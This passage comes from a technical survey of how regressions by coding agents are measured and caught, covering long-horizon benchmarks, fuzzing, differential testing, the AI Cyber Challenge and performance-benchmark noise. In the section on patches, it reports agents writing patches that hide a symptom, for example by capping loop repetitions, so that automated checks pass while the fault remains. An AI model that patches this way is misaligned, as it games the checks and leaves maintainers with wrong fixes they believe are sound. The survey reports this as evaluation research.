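Most coding benchmarks give the agent a fresh copy of the code for every task, so it never has to work on code it changed earlier. SWE-CI was an early attempt to change this. Its 100 tasks come from 68 Python projects, and each pairs an older version of a project with a newer one, on average 233 days and 71 commits (recorded changes) apart. The agent starts from the older version and must change it until the newer version's tests pass.

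It does so in up to 20 rounds. In each round, an "architect" agent reads the failing tests and the code and writes at most five requirements in plain language. A "programmer" agent then implements them, and the next round starts from whatever code results. Normally, the same model plays both roles.

Chen and colleagues' main score depends on the total number of passing tests, so a round that repairs ten tests and breaks four scores the same as one that repairs six and breaks none. They therefore also report a zero-regression rate, the share of tasks in which no passing test broke in any round. Most of the 20 models they tried had rates below 0.25, and only two, both versions of Claude Opus, exceeded 0.5.

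If the risk of a regression were constant over 20 rounds, a zero-regression rate of 0.25 would mean a 6.7% risk in each round, and a rate of 0.5 would mean 3.4%. The risk per round would be higher if some runs ended early. SWE-CI has no acceptance gate, so a round that breaks tests still feeds into the next one. The figures therefore measure how often agents produce regressions, and a gate running the same tests could have rejected all of them.

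Chen and colleagues also report that regressions become more frequent but smaller as the rounds go on. They suggest that the models meet the easy requirements first and then resort to trial and error on the hard ones. The evidence for this trend is weak. Regressions became more frequent for 12 of the 20 models and smaller for 11, and 20 coin tosses would produce 12 or more heads about a quarter of the time.

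SWE-Milestone gives a clearer picture of how damage builds up. Deng and colleagues grouped the commits of seven open-source projects, in five programming languages, into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of functionality. Some milestones depend on others, and the agent receives each one once it has completed those it depends on. It builds on its own code throughout. The average milestone has about 17 tests for new behaviour and 6,218 for existing behaviour, which allows separate measures of unfinished features and regressions:

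$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{fixed}}{\text{required}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{fixed} + 1}{\text{fixed} + \text{broken} + 1}.$$

Here "required" is the number of tests for new behaviour, "fixed" is how many of them the agent got to pass, and "broken" is how many tests for existing behaviour now fail. The score for a milestone is the harmonic mean of the two measures, which is low if either one is low.

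Suppose an agent fixes 12 of 17 required tests and breaks 20 old ones. Its recall is 71%, its precision 39% and its score 51%, yet 99.7% of the old tests still pass. Low precision means the agent broke many tests compared with the number it fixed, but the program may still mostly work.

The leading models scored over 80% when each milestone started from the developers' code, but when they had to build on their own code, the best score was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. No model fully completed more than 13.37% of the milestones, and the completed ones were mostly early. Since the models and milestones were the same, the difference must come largely from the state of the models' own earlier code.

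Deng and colleagues plot recall and precision as running totals over the course of a project. Recall rose in nearly a straight line, so agents were still implementing about as much of each late milestone as of each early one. Precision levelled off because so many older tests were failing by then that newly fixed ones made little difference.

Much of this late damage had started earlier. For Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers followed each test that went from passing to failing until it recovered or the project ended. Later in the projects, a growing share of these events were failures inherited from earlier milestones or tests that no longer ran at all, for example because a faulty component kept them from starting. This is the clearest violation of the independence assumption, since one mistake can cause failures in dozens of later milestones. A gate therefore also has to count a test that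 did not run as a failure.

As in SWE-CI, nothing stopped a bad change from staying in the code. The agents could write and run their own tests, but the benchmark's grading of one milestone had no effect on the next. Agents that kept editing the same files without running tests did worst. Running tests very often did not help either, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did so and scored lower than agents that tested in moderation. Both benchmarks used models from early 2026 or before. In SWE-CI, each company's newer models always beat its older ones, so current models would probably do better on both.

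### Decay in the code itself

A program can pass all its tests and still become harder to change. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this directly with *SlopCodeBench*, a benchmark of 36 programming problems divided into 196 checkpoints. For each problem, the agent writes a program at the first checkpoint and extends it at each later one, without ever seeing the tests. One problem starts with a tool for searching Python files and later adds other languages and more complicated search patterns. An agent that wrote the rules for Python into every function then has a lot to rewrite.

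The first of their two measures, structural erosion, concerns complexity. The cyclomatic complexity $CC$ of a function is roughly the number of decisions in it plus one. Orlanski and colleagues give each function $f$ a mass that also takes account of its length in lines, $L$:

$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{L(f)}.$$

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. For instance, a function with complexity 20 and 100 lines has a mass of 200, and a function with complexity 4 and 25 lines has a mass of 20. A program with one function of the first kind and ten of the second has an erosion of 50%. The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

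Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The main function of one Claude Opus 4.7 program grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' programs and 0.34 in 473 Python projects on GitHub. Established projects may not be a fair match for young programs that add a whole feature at every step, but erosion also rose less often in the human projects, in 53% of them over their histories. Chen and colleagues also found that all 20 of their models did worse than human code on an index of maintainability, although most did better on surface conventions such as line length and naming.

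*SlopCodeBench* offers little evidence that decay of this kind leads to regressions over its three to eight checkpoints. A prompt warning against bloated code cut GPT 5.5's erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints at which it passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. The harm may take longer to appear, or tidier code may matter less than getting the details right.

That 14.8% was the best result among the 15 models in the paper, and later models have barely improved on it. Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the benchmark lists GPT 6 Astra at 16.33%, or 32 checkpoints instead of 29, and Claude Opus 5.5 at 14.29%. GPT 6 Astra's erosion of 0.56 is no better than GPT 5.5's.

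These low scores can include failures that are not regressions. Each checkpoint also includes all the tests from earlier checkpoints, which Orlanski and colleagues call regression tests. If the agent fails to get a feature working at the second checkpoint, that feature's tests keep failing at the third and fourth, although nothing that worked has broken. Leaving out the earlier tests raises GPT 6 Astra's result to 31.63%. It still fails most checkpoints, partly because the agent has to infer some edge cases that the specification does not mention.

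### Large programs written by teams of agents

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini describes an experiment at Anthropic in early 2026. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks and just under $20,000 writing a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel. Near the end, the agents began to break existing functionality frequently when they added features. Carlini responded with continuous integration, which runs the tests automatically on each new commit, and with stricter rules to block commits that broke existing code.

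This helped, but new features and bug fixes still frequently broke things, so Carlini only partly succeeded in removing the compiler's remaining limitations despite trying hard. If nearly every change breaks something, a gate that catches regressions will reject nearly every change, and development becomes very slow. The compiler by this point passed 99% of most compiler test suites but could not build every project. Carlini warns that it is easy to see tests pass and wrongly assume the job is done.

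Teams also face regressions caused by two changes that are each harmless alone. Suppose one agent changes a function to return prices in cents while another, in a different file, writes new code that expects euros. Each agent's tests pass, and the version-control system Git combines the changes without reporting a conflict, since they touch different lines. Carlini's team met a related difficulty when compiling Linux. To find faults, the harness built most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only some files with the new one. Once every file worked this way, some pairs of files still failed together even though they worked separately. Sixteen simultaneous changes form 120 pairs and 1,000 form almost half a million, so a gate has to test the combined program as well as each change.

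A low number of merge conflicts is weak evidence that a team is avoiding regressions. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Wilson Lin describes a web browser that thousands of agents built at the software company Cursor, and says the company expected imperfections in the code. The Decoder quotes Cursor as saying that hundreds of agents pushed changes to the same branch "with minimal conflicts". The agents therefore rarely edited the same lines in incompatible ways, but this doesn't show how often one agent's work broke another's.

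Agents can also avoid conflicts by not editing each other's files. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which teams of up to 80 agents built a fantasy game. Teams running Claude Opus 4.6 opened 980 pull requests and merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Teams running Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but the typical agent hardly edited files that others had written. Only teams running Claude Sonnet 5 both shared files and had a high merge rate. All the games were bad, including those from teams with high merge rates.

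By November 2026, teams of agents had grown to 1,000 or more. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* reports that over 1,000 agents running Claude Fable 5.2 wrote, tested and reviewed a working operating system in eight days. Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how 1,000 agents produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent worked on its own Git branch and submitted its proofs to a shared main branch, where a grader checked them.

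Proofs suit this arrangement unusually well. These were written in Lean, a language in which the computer checks every step, and each proof depends only on the statements of the earlier results it uses. An agent can therefore replace another's proof of the same statement without making any later proof wrong. If it changes the statement, the later proofs that no longer follow fail to compile. In ordinary software, a function's declared inputs and outputs specify much less. After the switch from euros to cents, the price is still declared as a number, so the program still compiles.

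## Fuzzing: searching for failures with generated inputs

Most of the tests described so far use inputs somebody chose, so they miss faults on inputs nobody thought of. A fuzzer generates its own inputs, often more than a thousand per second, and needs no expected values.

Most modern fuzzers are coverage-guided, meaning that they record which parts of the program each input reaches. They work in a loop:

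1. Start with a few sample inputs, called seeds.
2. Pick a seed and mutate it at random, for example by changing or deleting some bytes.
3. Run the program on the result.
4. If the program fails, report the input. If the input reached new code, add it to the seeds. Otherwise discard it.
5. Go back to step 2.

Suppose a program accepts only files that begin with the letters DATA, and compares the letters one at a time. Four random bytes have a 1 in $256^4$ chance of matching, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps files that reach new code and builds on them, so it keeps a file with the correct first letter because that file reaches the second comparison. If it sets one of the four bytes, chosen at random, to a random value each time, it needs about $4 \times 256 = 1{,}024$ attempts per letter, or about 4,100 in all.

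The fuzzer also needs a driver, a short program that passes the generated bytes to the function under test. Engineers often call the driver a harness too, but it is unrelated to an agent's harness. In a self-modifying agent, the natural targets are ordinary code, such as the file editor or the parser that reads the model's commands. Fuzzing the whole agent would take a series of model calls for every input, which is too slow and expensive for millions of runs.

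### What counts as a failure

A fuzzer can only report what its oracle detects.

| Oracle | What the fuzzer reports | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crash or hang | The program stops with an error or exceeds a time limit | Wrong output, and memory errors that happen not to crash |
| Sanitizer | Extra checks built into the program detect an illegal operation, such as reading beyond the end of a block of memory | Wrong output, and illegal operations of other kinds |
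| Stated property | The output breaks a rule that should hold for every input | Wrong output that obeys the rule |
| Comparison with another version | Two versions give different outputs | Faults that both versions share |

The largest gap in fuzzing is wrong output that doesn't cause a crash. A pricing function can overcharge every customer without crashing, so a fuzzer that looks only for crashes could test it for a year without reporting the error.

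Sanitizers matter most for languages such as C, in which a program can overwrite its own memory. Python prevents most such errors, so a fuzzer testing a Python agent mainly finds uncaught exceptions. Some of these are the right response to a malformed input, and treating them as failures would cause false rejections.

### Stated properties

In property-based testing, the tester writes a rule that should hold for every input in some range, and a tool searches for a counterexample. A common rule is the round trip. For example, decoding an encoded text should return the original. Other rules relate two outputs without specifying either value, such as $\sin(\pi - x) = \sin(x)$.

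Testers can easily write a plausible rule that is wrong. In the shop from the earlier examples, 99 items cost 990 and 100 items cost 900, because the bulk price starts at 100 items. The shop intends this, but a property-based test would report it as a bug if its rule were that ordering one more item never lowers the total price.

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, had an agent running Claude Opus 4.1 test 100 Python packages. The agent read the code and documentation, used them to propose properties the code should satisfy, tested these with the tool Hypothesis, and reviewed each failure before reporting it. It produced 984 bug reports at $5.56 each. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 50 from the 80% of reports that a model had rated highest, and judged 56% of them valid. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from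 42% to 70%.

The agent found the kind of fault that a crash oracle misses. A function in the numerical library NumPy drew random numbers that should never be negative, but rounding errors sometimes made them negative. A function in a toolkit for Amazon's cloud was supposed to split a dictionary into chunks but returned the first chunk over and over. The maintainers of both projects accepted fixes.

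The agent could not always tell a bug from odd but intended behavior. It reported that a date library sometimes placed Easter on a day other than Sunday, and the maintainers replied that this was intended and came from a difference between calendars. The two reviewers also often disagreed before discussing their verdicts. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 56% of reports valid, each real bug costs about $10 in model use, but someone with expertise still has to sort the reports.

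### The old version as the oracle

Differential fuzzing runs two programs on the same generated inputs and reports any difference in output. For a self-modifying agent, the obvious second program is the version before the change. Let $U$ be the set of inputs on which the change should leave the behaviour alone. The fuzzer then searches for an input that violates

$$P'(x) = P(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in U.$$

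If the change only tidies the code or makes it faster, $U$ contains every input and the old version supplies all the expected values.

Suppose an agent rewrites the shop's pricing function to run faster and accidentally gives the bulk price to orders of more than 100 items, instead of 100 or more. The old tests, which order 5 and 200 items, still pass. The fuzzer draws order sizes at random between 1 and 1,000 and compares the two versions. Only an order of exactly 100 reveals the mistake, with a price of 900 in the old version and 1,000 in the new one. The chance that 2,000 random orders include it is

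$$1 - 0.999^{2000} \approx 86\%.$$

Coverage guidance does not help here, because an order of size 100 executes only lines of code that other orders have already executed. There are few enough order sizes to try them all, but most programs have far too many possible inputs for that.

Now suppose the shop starts the bulk price at 50 items. The two versions should differ on every order from 50 to 99, so the tester has to leave those orders out of $U$. The comparison still checks all the other orders, but the fuzzer would not report a mistake in the new prices, such as charging 8 per item for an order of 60. Bug fixes raise the same difficulty, because the old version's output is wrong. Programs that print the time or use random numbers also produce differences that don't indicate a bug.

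Refactorings written by language models often change a program's behaviour. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, asked six models to simplify or speed up short Python programs, and told them to return the original if they could not do so safely. Dristi and Dwyer then compared 3,538 rewrites with the originals on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs each. The share that behaved differently ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. Rewrites meant to simplify code were about as likely to change its behaviour as those meant to speed it up.

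The programs' existing tests missed 202 of the 933 faulty rewrites, or about 22%. If all the correct rewrites passed, 7% of the passing rewrites were wrong. Having more tests made no visible difference, since the tests missed nearly the same share of faulty rewrites in a set of programs with about 21 tests per problem as in another with only three. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that the extra tests mostly exercise the same paths through the code. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but that would not improve the tests' ability to catch them.

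### What a clean campaign shows

A fuzzing campaign that finds nothing still gives some information about how often the program fails. Suppose each input is an independent draw from the same distribution and causes a failure with probability $q$. The chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-q)^n$. If this is below 5%, a clean campaign would be surprising, so one can rule out such values of $q$ with 95% confidence. What remains is

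$$q \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3.

After 1,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.3%, and after a million it is three in a million. A tool that fails three times in a million and runs 100,000 times a day will fail about once every three days. In the pricing example, 2,000 orders without a difference would give a bound of 0.15%. The true failure rate is 0.1%, so the bound is correct even though the program has a bug.

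*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) defines residual risk as the probability that the next input reveals a bug when testing has found none so far. Because an undiscovered bug is one kind of undiscovered behaviour, this risk cannot exceed the probability that the next input reveals any new behaviour. That probability is easier to estimate, because fuzzing reveals many new behaviours even if it never reveals a bug.

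The method comes from ecology. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compares a fuzzer to a biologist who catches insects in a rainforest and wants to know how many species are still missing from the collection. Each input is an insect, and its species is the path that it takes through the program. If $f_1$ is the number of paths that exactly one input has taken, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input takes a new path is

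$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

To see why, pick one of the $n$ inputs at random and set it aside. The chance that none of the others took its path is exactly $f_1/n$. If the inputs are drawn independently, the next input is no different from the one set aside, so it has about the same chance of taking a new path.

Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
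| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths taken by exactly one input | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | About 1.5 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| The $3/n$ bound on the failure rate | 0.05 in a million | 0.02 in a million |

The campaign found no crashes. The $3/n$ bound is much lower than the Good–Turing estimate because it concerns only failures. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for deciding when to stop, since it shows whether the fuzzer is still discovering anything.

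Both calculations assume that every input comes from the same distribution, but coverage-guided fuzzing breaks this assumption by design. In the DATA example, the fuzzer's early files all fail the check on the first four letters, so even thousands of clean runs are no evidence against a bug in the code behind that check. Once a seed passes the check, files made by changing the rest of it pass too, and the bug may appear quickly. Böhme saw such a jump when he tried to predict how many of libjpeg-turbo's statements AFL would reach. Ten minutes into the campaign, his method predicted 71.7% coverage at the fifteenth minute, but AFL reached 83.3%.

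Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for independent inputs substantially understate the residual risk in coverage-guided campaigns. An engineer who relied on these estimators might stop fuzzing orders of magnitude too early.

The Good–Turing estimate can also be too high. A single run often reaches many new pieces of code together, and the formula counts each one separately. If five runs reach six pieces of code that are each seen only once, the estimate is 6/5, but a probability can't exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that reach at least one such piece. If there are three, the estimate is 3/5. On eight real programs, this method reduced the median error to a fifth.

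Even a perfect estimate would apply only to the fuzzer's mix of inputs and to failures its oracle detects. An agent's editor will mostly receive ordinary source files, which may cause failures more or less often than mutated ones.

### The cost of the next bug

If a fraction $q$ of inputs trigger a bug, a fuzzer needs about $1/q$ inputs to find it. Suppose a program has four bugs, triggered by one in 100,000, one in 1 million, one in 10 million and one in 100 million inputs. A computer that tries a million inputs a day will typically find the two most common bugs within a day. Ten computers will find those two in a tenth of the time, but by the end of the day they will typically have found only one more.

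Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed campaigns on almost 300 open-source programs and found that twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time, but that finding each additional bug within the same time requires multiplying the number of machines. They estimated the effect of adding machines by rescaling the times recorded in their campaigns, as if the machines could share all discoveries instantly, so real campaigns would need more machines than these estimates suggest.

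This makes fuzzing in an acceptance gate much better at catching the return of known faults than at finding rare new ones. The gate can save every input that once caused a failure or reached new code, and replay these inputs on each new version with little computation. Searching for faults that no earlier campaign triggered takes steadily more computation. However, Böhme and Falk's result assumes that the fuzzer stays the same. A new driver or a different method can expose bugs that adding machines would not.

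### Drivers written by language models

Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes open-source software and helped fix over 11,000 vulnerabilities in eight years, according to Google (2024). A fuzzer can only test code that a driver calls, and drivers take time to write, so Google had language models write them. In an early trial on tinyxml2, a library for reading XML files, the new drivers raised the share of code covered from 38% to 69%, SecurityWeek reported.

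By late 2024, fuzzing with drivers that models had written or improved had uncovered 26 new vulnerabilities, including one in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. According to SC Media, Google said that the OpenSSL flaw had gone unnoticed for 20 years despite hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing, and that the existing drivers could not have found any of the 26. A low residual-risk estimate based on those drivers would therefore have been misleading, however long the fuzzing ran.

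Model-written drivers can cause false alarms. If a driver passes a function something that the function's documentation forbids, the resulting crash comes from an error in the driver. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) describes improvements that raised the success rate by about 20% on 243 OSS-Fuzz targets when the model had three attempts. The drivers still raised false alarms because the models got the library's usage rules wrong, such as which part of a program must free a block of memory.

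### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest test of automated bug finding and repair so far is the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the 2025 final, systems from seven teams worked on open-source C and Java projects for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted 63 bugs, most written by hand so that no model could have seen them in training. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of these bugs and patched 43, taking an average of 45 minutes per patch.

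DARPA also reports an average cost of $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines this as the cost of one success of any kind, including a correct verdict on another tool's warning, so it is not the average cost of fixing a bug. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted bug that at least one of them patched. The $8,300 includes a lot of duplicated work because the teams competed on the same bugs.

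Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later measured how many of the bugs ordinary fuzzing would have found. Given 16 processor cores and up to six hours per driver, it found 34 of the 63 bugs, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where many inputs need a complicated structure and many faults exhaust time or memory instead of causing a crash. The competing systems, nearly all of which also used language models to write inputs, found 22 bugs that ordinary fuzzing missed. In 15 of these cases, the system had been told which recent change to examine. An acceptance gate always checks a known change, so it has the same advantage.

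Some failures came from the oracle. One planted bug in the video decoder dav1d was an integer overflow, which the usual memory sanitizer does not detect, and only one team's system handled it correctly. Another bug crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that ran each input once discarded valid evidence.

The systems also found bugs that nobody had planted. Zhang and colleagues count 25 in ten projects, while DARPA initially announced 18. The finalists kept working after the competition and had found 83 vulnerabilities in critical software by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Zhang and colleagues also report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was strikingly good at finding and repairing bugs in early 2026. Together with the OpenSSL flaw, these results indicate that years of fuzzing leave many bugs behind, especially where no driver reaches the code or where an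 input must meet conditions that random changes rarely satisfy. The counts are only a minimum, because language models miss bugs too. For instance, neither ordinary fuzzing nor any competing system found two planted bugs that required working through several steps of encryption.

### Patches that only stop the crash

Patches in the competition had to stop the crash and pass the project's tests, and *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that the organisers also checked them by hand afterwards. Zhang and colleagues measured the difference this manual check makes by giving the crashing input for each of 63 planted bugs to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, and to a minimal agent built for patching. Claude Code produced patches for 53 of the bugs that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the tests, but experts judged 20 of these patches wrong. The minimal agent produced 57 patches that passed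 the same automatic checks, but 26 were wrong.

Some of the wrong patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause. When a program got stuck in an infinite loop, the agents often capped the number of repetitions. This removes the hang, so a fuzzer that checks only for crashes and hangs finds no failure, even though the program may now stop halfway through a large but valid file.

The two highest-scoring teams did better, with 84% and 79% of their submitted patches correct. All the patches from a third team, Shellphish, were correct. Its system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch, but Zhang and colleagues think strict filtering and the particular bugs it patched explain much of this result.

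Other wrong patches removed the crash but broke something else. One for the image library libavif produced wrong colours along edges. Another, for a library that unpacks archives, rewrote links between files when it should only have checked them. Differential fuzzing suits such faults because a security fix should leave the output for harmless files unchanged, so the unpatched program can serve as the oracle for those files.

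## Measuring speed: performance benchmarks and their noise

A patch can leave every output unchanged and still make the program slower. Functional tests and differential fuzzing compare outputs, so they miss the slowdown unless a run exceeds a time limit. A performance benchmark can catch it by timing both versions on the same workload. If the old version takes time $T_{\text{old}}$ and the new one $T_{\text{new}}$, the speed-up is $T_{\text{old}}/T_{\text{new}}$. A speed-up of 1.25 means the new version takes 20% less time.

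Timings vary even when the code stays the same. The first runs are often slow because the data is not yet in the cache (a small, fast memory close to the processor) and because languages such as Java compile the most frequently run code while the program runs. Testers discard some early runs as a warm-up. On a rented cloud machine, other customers' programs compete for the same caches and memory. Processors also change their clock speed with temperature.

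Averaging over many runs reduces errors that vary from run to run, but not errors that are the same in every run, such as those that the position of a program's code and data in memory can cause.

### How an irrelevant setting can reverse a result

Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009), in *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, tested whether a compiler's O3 optimisation level makes programs faster than O2. They built one program 33 times, changing only the order in which the linker joined the compiled files. Depending on that order, O3 seemed to make the program anywhere from 7% slower to 8% faster. They ran the O2 and O3 versions five times for each order, and the differences were reproducible. The link order determined whether O3 appeared to speed up or slow down five of the 12 programs they tried on the same machine.

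The size of the Unix environment had a similar effect. The environment is a list of settings that the operating system puts in a program's memory before the program starts, so a longer list shifts the program's data. In one tiny test program, lengthening a setting the program never used often changed the running time by about 33%, and once by almost 300%.

On a simulated processor, the researchers traced one of these effects to its cause. A busy loop ran faster when it fitted into a single cache line, the block of memory a processor loads at once, and the link order affected whether it fitted.

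Almost any edit to a compiled program moves some of its code, so an acceptance gate may accept a new version that is faster only because of its layout. Running the same build a thousand times would only repeat the false result. Mytkowicz and colleagues recommend measuring both versions under many randomly chosen setups and comparing the two distributions. They found that none of 133 recent research papers had dealt with the problem adequately.

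### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the running times of each version vary with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a tester wants to detect a true difference of $\delta$. With $n$ runs of each version, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. The tester reports a difference if the measured one exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which limits false alarms to 5%. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

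$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \approx 2(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

With $\sigma = 5\%$ and $\delta = 1\%$, this gives $15.68 \times 25 = 392$ runs of each version. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs:

| Difference to detect, with a spread of 5% | Runs of each version | Total time at one minute per run |
| --- | --- | --- |
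| 5% | 16 | About half an hour |
| 1% | 392 | 13 hours |
| 0.5% | 1,568 | 2 days |
| 0.1% | 39,200 | 54 days |

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, that both versions have the same known spread, and that there are enough runs for the averages to follow a normal distribution. Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If another customer's job slows the machine for an hour, 60 consecutive one-minute runs share the same error. A tester who runs the old version all morning and the new one all afternoon could easily mistake that slowdown for a regression.

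Alternating the two versions spreads slow disturbances over both. The tester can also treat each old run and the new run next to it as a pair, and analyse the differences within pairs. If the two times in a pair have correlation $\rho$, the number of pairs needed is

$$n_{\text{pairs}} \approx 2(1-\rho)(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, about 39 pairs are enough, compared with 392 separate runs of each version. With $\rho = 0$, pairing saves nothing.

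Bulej, Horký and colleagues (2020), in *Duet Benchmarking*, ran both versions at the same time on shared cloud machines, so that most disturbances would affect both. Accuracy improved fivefold on average for one group of workloads and 37-fold for another. The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so narrowing it fivefold would otherwise take 25 times as many runs. For cloud functions, small programs that a provider runs on demand, *Increasing Efficiency and Result Reliability of Continuous Benchmarking for FaaS Applications* (2024) reports accurate comparisons from as few as 100 results. However, two versions running side by side may slow each other down by competing for the same cache, and pairing does not correct for memory layout.

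### Slowdowns too small to detect

Suppose a gate runs each version 392 times and rejects a change if the new version is slower by a statistically significant amount. With the 5% spread, it catches a 1% slowdown 80% of the time, but a 0.2% slowdown only about 8% of the time. If an agent proposes 100 changes that each slow the program by 0.2%, the gate accepts about 92 of them, and the program ends up 20% slower.

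A gate can catch this by also comparing each new version with a fixed old one. A 20% gap is detectable within a few runs, but the comparison does not show which changes caused it.

Change-point detection searches the whole history of measurements for the responsible change. One widely used algorithm, E-Divisive Means, finds the point where the measurements before and after differ most. It then shuffles the measurements many times to see how often chance alone produces such a large difference. If this happens rarely, the algorithm records a change point and repeats the search on each side. *The Use of Change Point Detection to Identify Software Performance Regressions* (Daly, Brown and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to continuous integration, and *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (Costa, Tucci and colleagues, 2026) compares change-point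 detection methods. According to *8 Years of Optimizing Apache Otava* (2025), developers reduced the computation from cubic in the length of the series to constant.

The advantage comes from pooling runs from many versions. Suppose one change makes the program 1% slower, and the gate runs each version ten times. Comparing neighbouring versions catches the slowdown about 6.5% of the time. Once there are 40 versions on each side of the change, the history holds 400 runs per side, about as many as the formula requires. In practice, the algorithm needs somewhat more, because it also has to locate the change and because other changes affect the speed.

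By then, the agent has built dozens of later versions on the slow one, so removing the change may be difficult. Change-point detection also works poorly on a long series of 0.2% slowdowns, which form a slope with no clear step. The algorithm may divide the slope into a few steps and attribute them to changes that had little effect. New hardware produces steps too, and rerunning an old version on the new machine shows whether the code or the machine caused the step.

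### Benchmarks for agents that speed up code

Three benchmarks test how well agents can make established open-source projects faster, comparing their patches with those of expert developers. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) has 102 tasks, *SWE-Perf* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has 140, and *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) has 498.

| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
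| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the benchmark times | Performance tests written by a language model | The project's own unit tests | A separate workload, written by hand |
| How it checks correctness | The performance tests also compare outputs with expected ones | The same unit tests must pass | The project's unit tests must pass |
| How it scores an agent | Share of tasks with at least 95% of the expert's speed-up | Average reduction in running time that is statistically secure | Average ratio of the agent's speed-up to the expert's |

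GSO scores have risen quickly. In May 2025, every agent succeeded on less than 5% of tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO*, a later collection of results, lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 44.1% and GPT-5.5 at 40.2%. The published SWE-Perf results are from 2025, when the best agent cut running time by 2.26% and the experts cut it by 10.85%.

After a warm-up, SWE-Perf times each test 20 times and drops outliers. It then reduces all the original version's times by 1%, 2% and so on. The score is the largest reduction at which the new version is still significantly faster. If the original took about 10 seconds and the new version takes 9, the score is somewhat below 10%.

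Even so, most of SWE-Perf's expert speed-ups do not hold up reliably on other machines. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, ran the expert patches from all three benchmarks on four types of cloud machine, three times on each:

| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Expert patch faster than the original in all 12 replays | 91 | 48 | 470 |
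| Expert patch meets the benchmark's own standard in all 12 | 39 | 11 | 411 |
| Median change in running time | −54.20% | −0.03% | −56.04% |

Requiring success in all 12 replays is strict, since a patch that meets the standard 95% of the time would pass all 12 only 54% of the time. SWE-Perf's median is also conservative, because its score counts only the secure part of a gain. But the timings on SWE-Perf were no noisier than on the other two benchmarks. The gains were too small, probably because ordinary unit tests put little load on the code that the expert improved. A self-modifying agent that times its own unit tests would have the same problem.

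The scoring rule can matter as much as the timing. In April 2026 the leading SWE-fficiency score among eight agents that Chen and colleagues compared was 0.225, by Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that agents achieve less than a quarter of the experts' speed-up. Yet that model's median ratio was 0.986, almost level with the experts. The benchmark combines the ratios $r_i$ for its $N$ tasks with a harmonic mean,

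$$\frac{N}{\sum_i 1/r_i}.$$

A task on which the agent matches the expert adds 1 to the denominator, but one task on which Claude Opus 4.5 had a ratio of 0.00134 added 746, a third of the total. A patch can get a ratio this low without slowing the program down, if it leaves the speed unchanged and the expert made the program 746 times faster. When Chen and colleagues treated every ratio below 0.5 as 0.5, the model's score rose to 0.904, but its rank fell from first to third.

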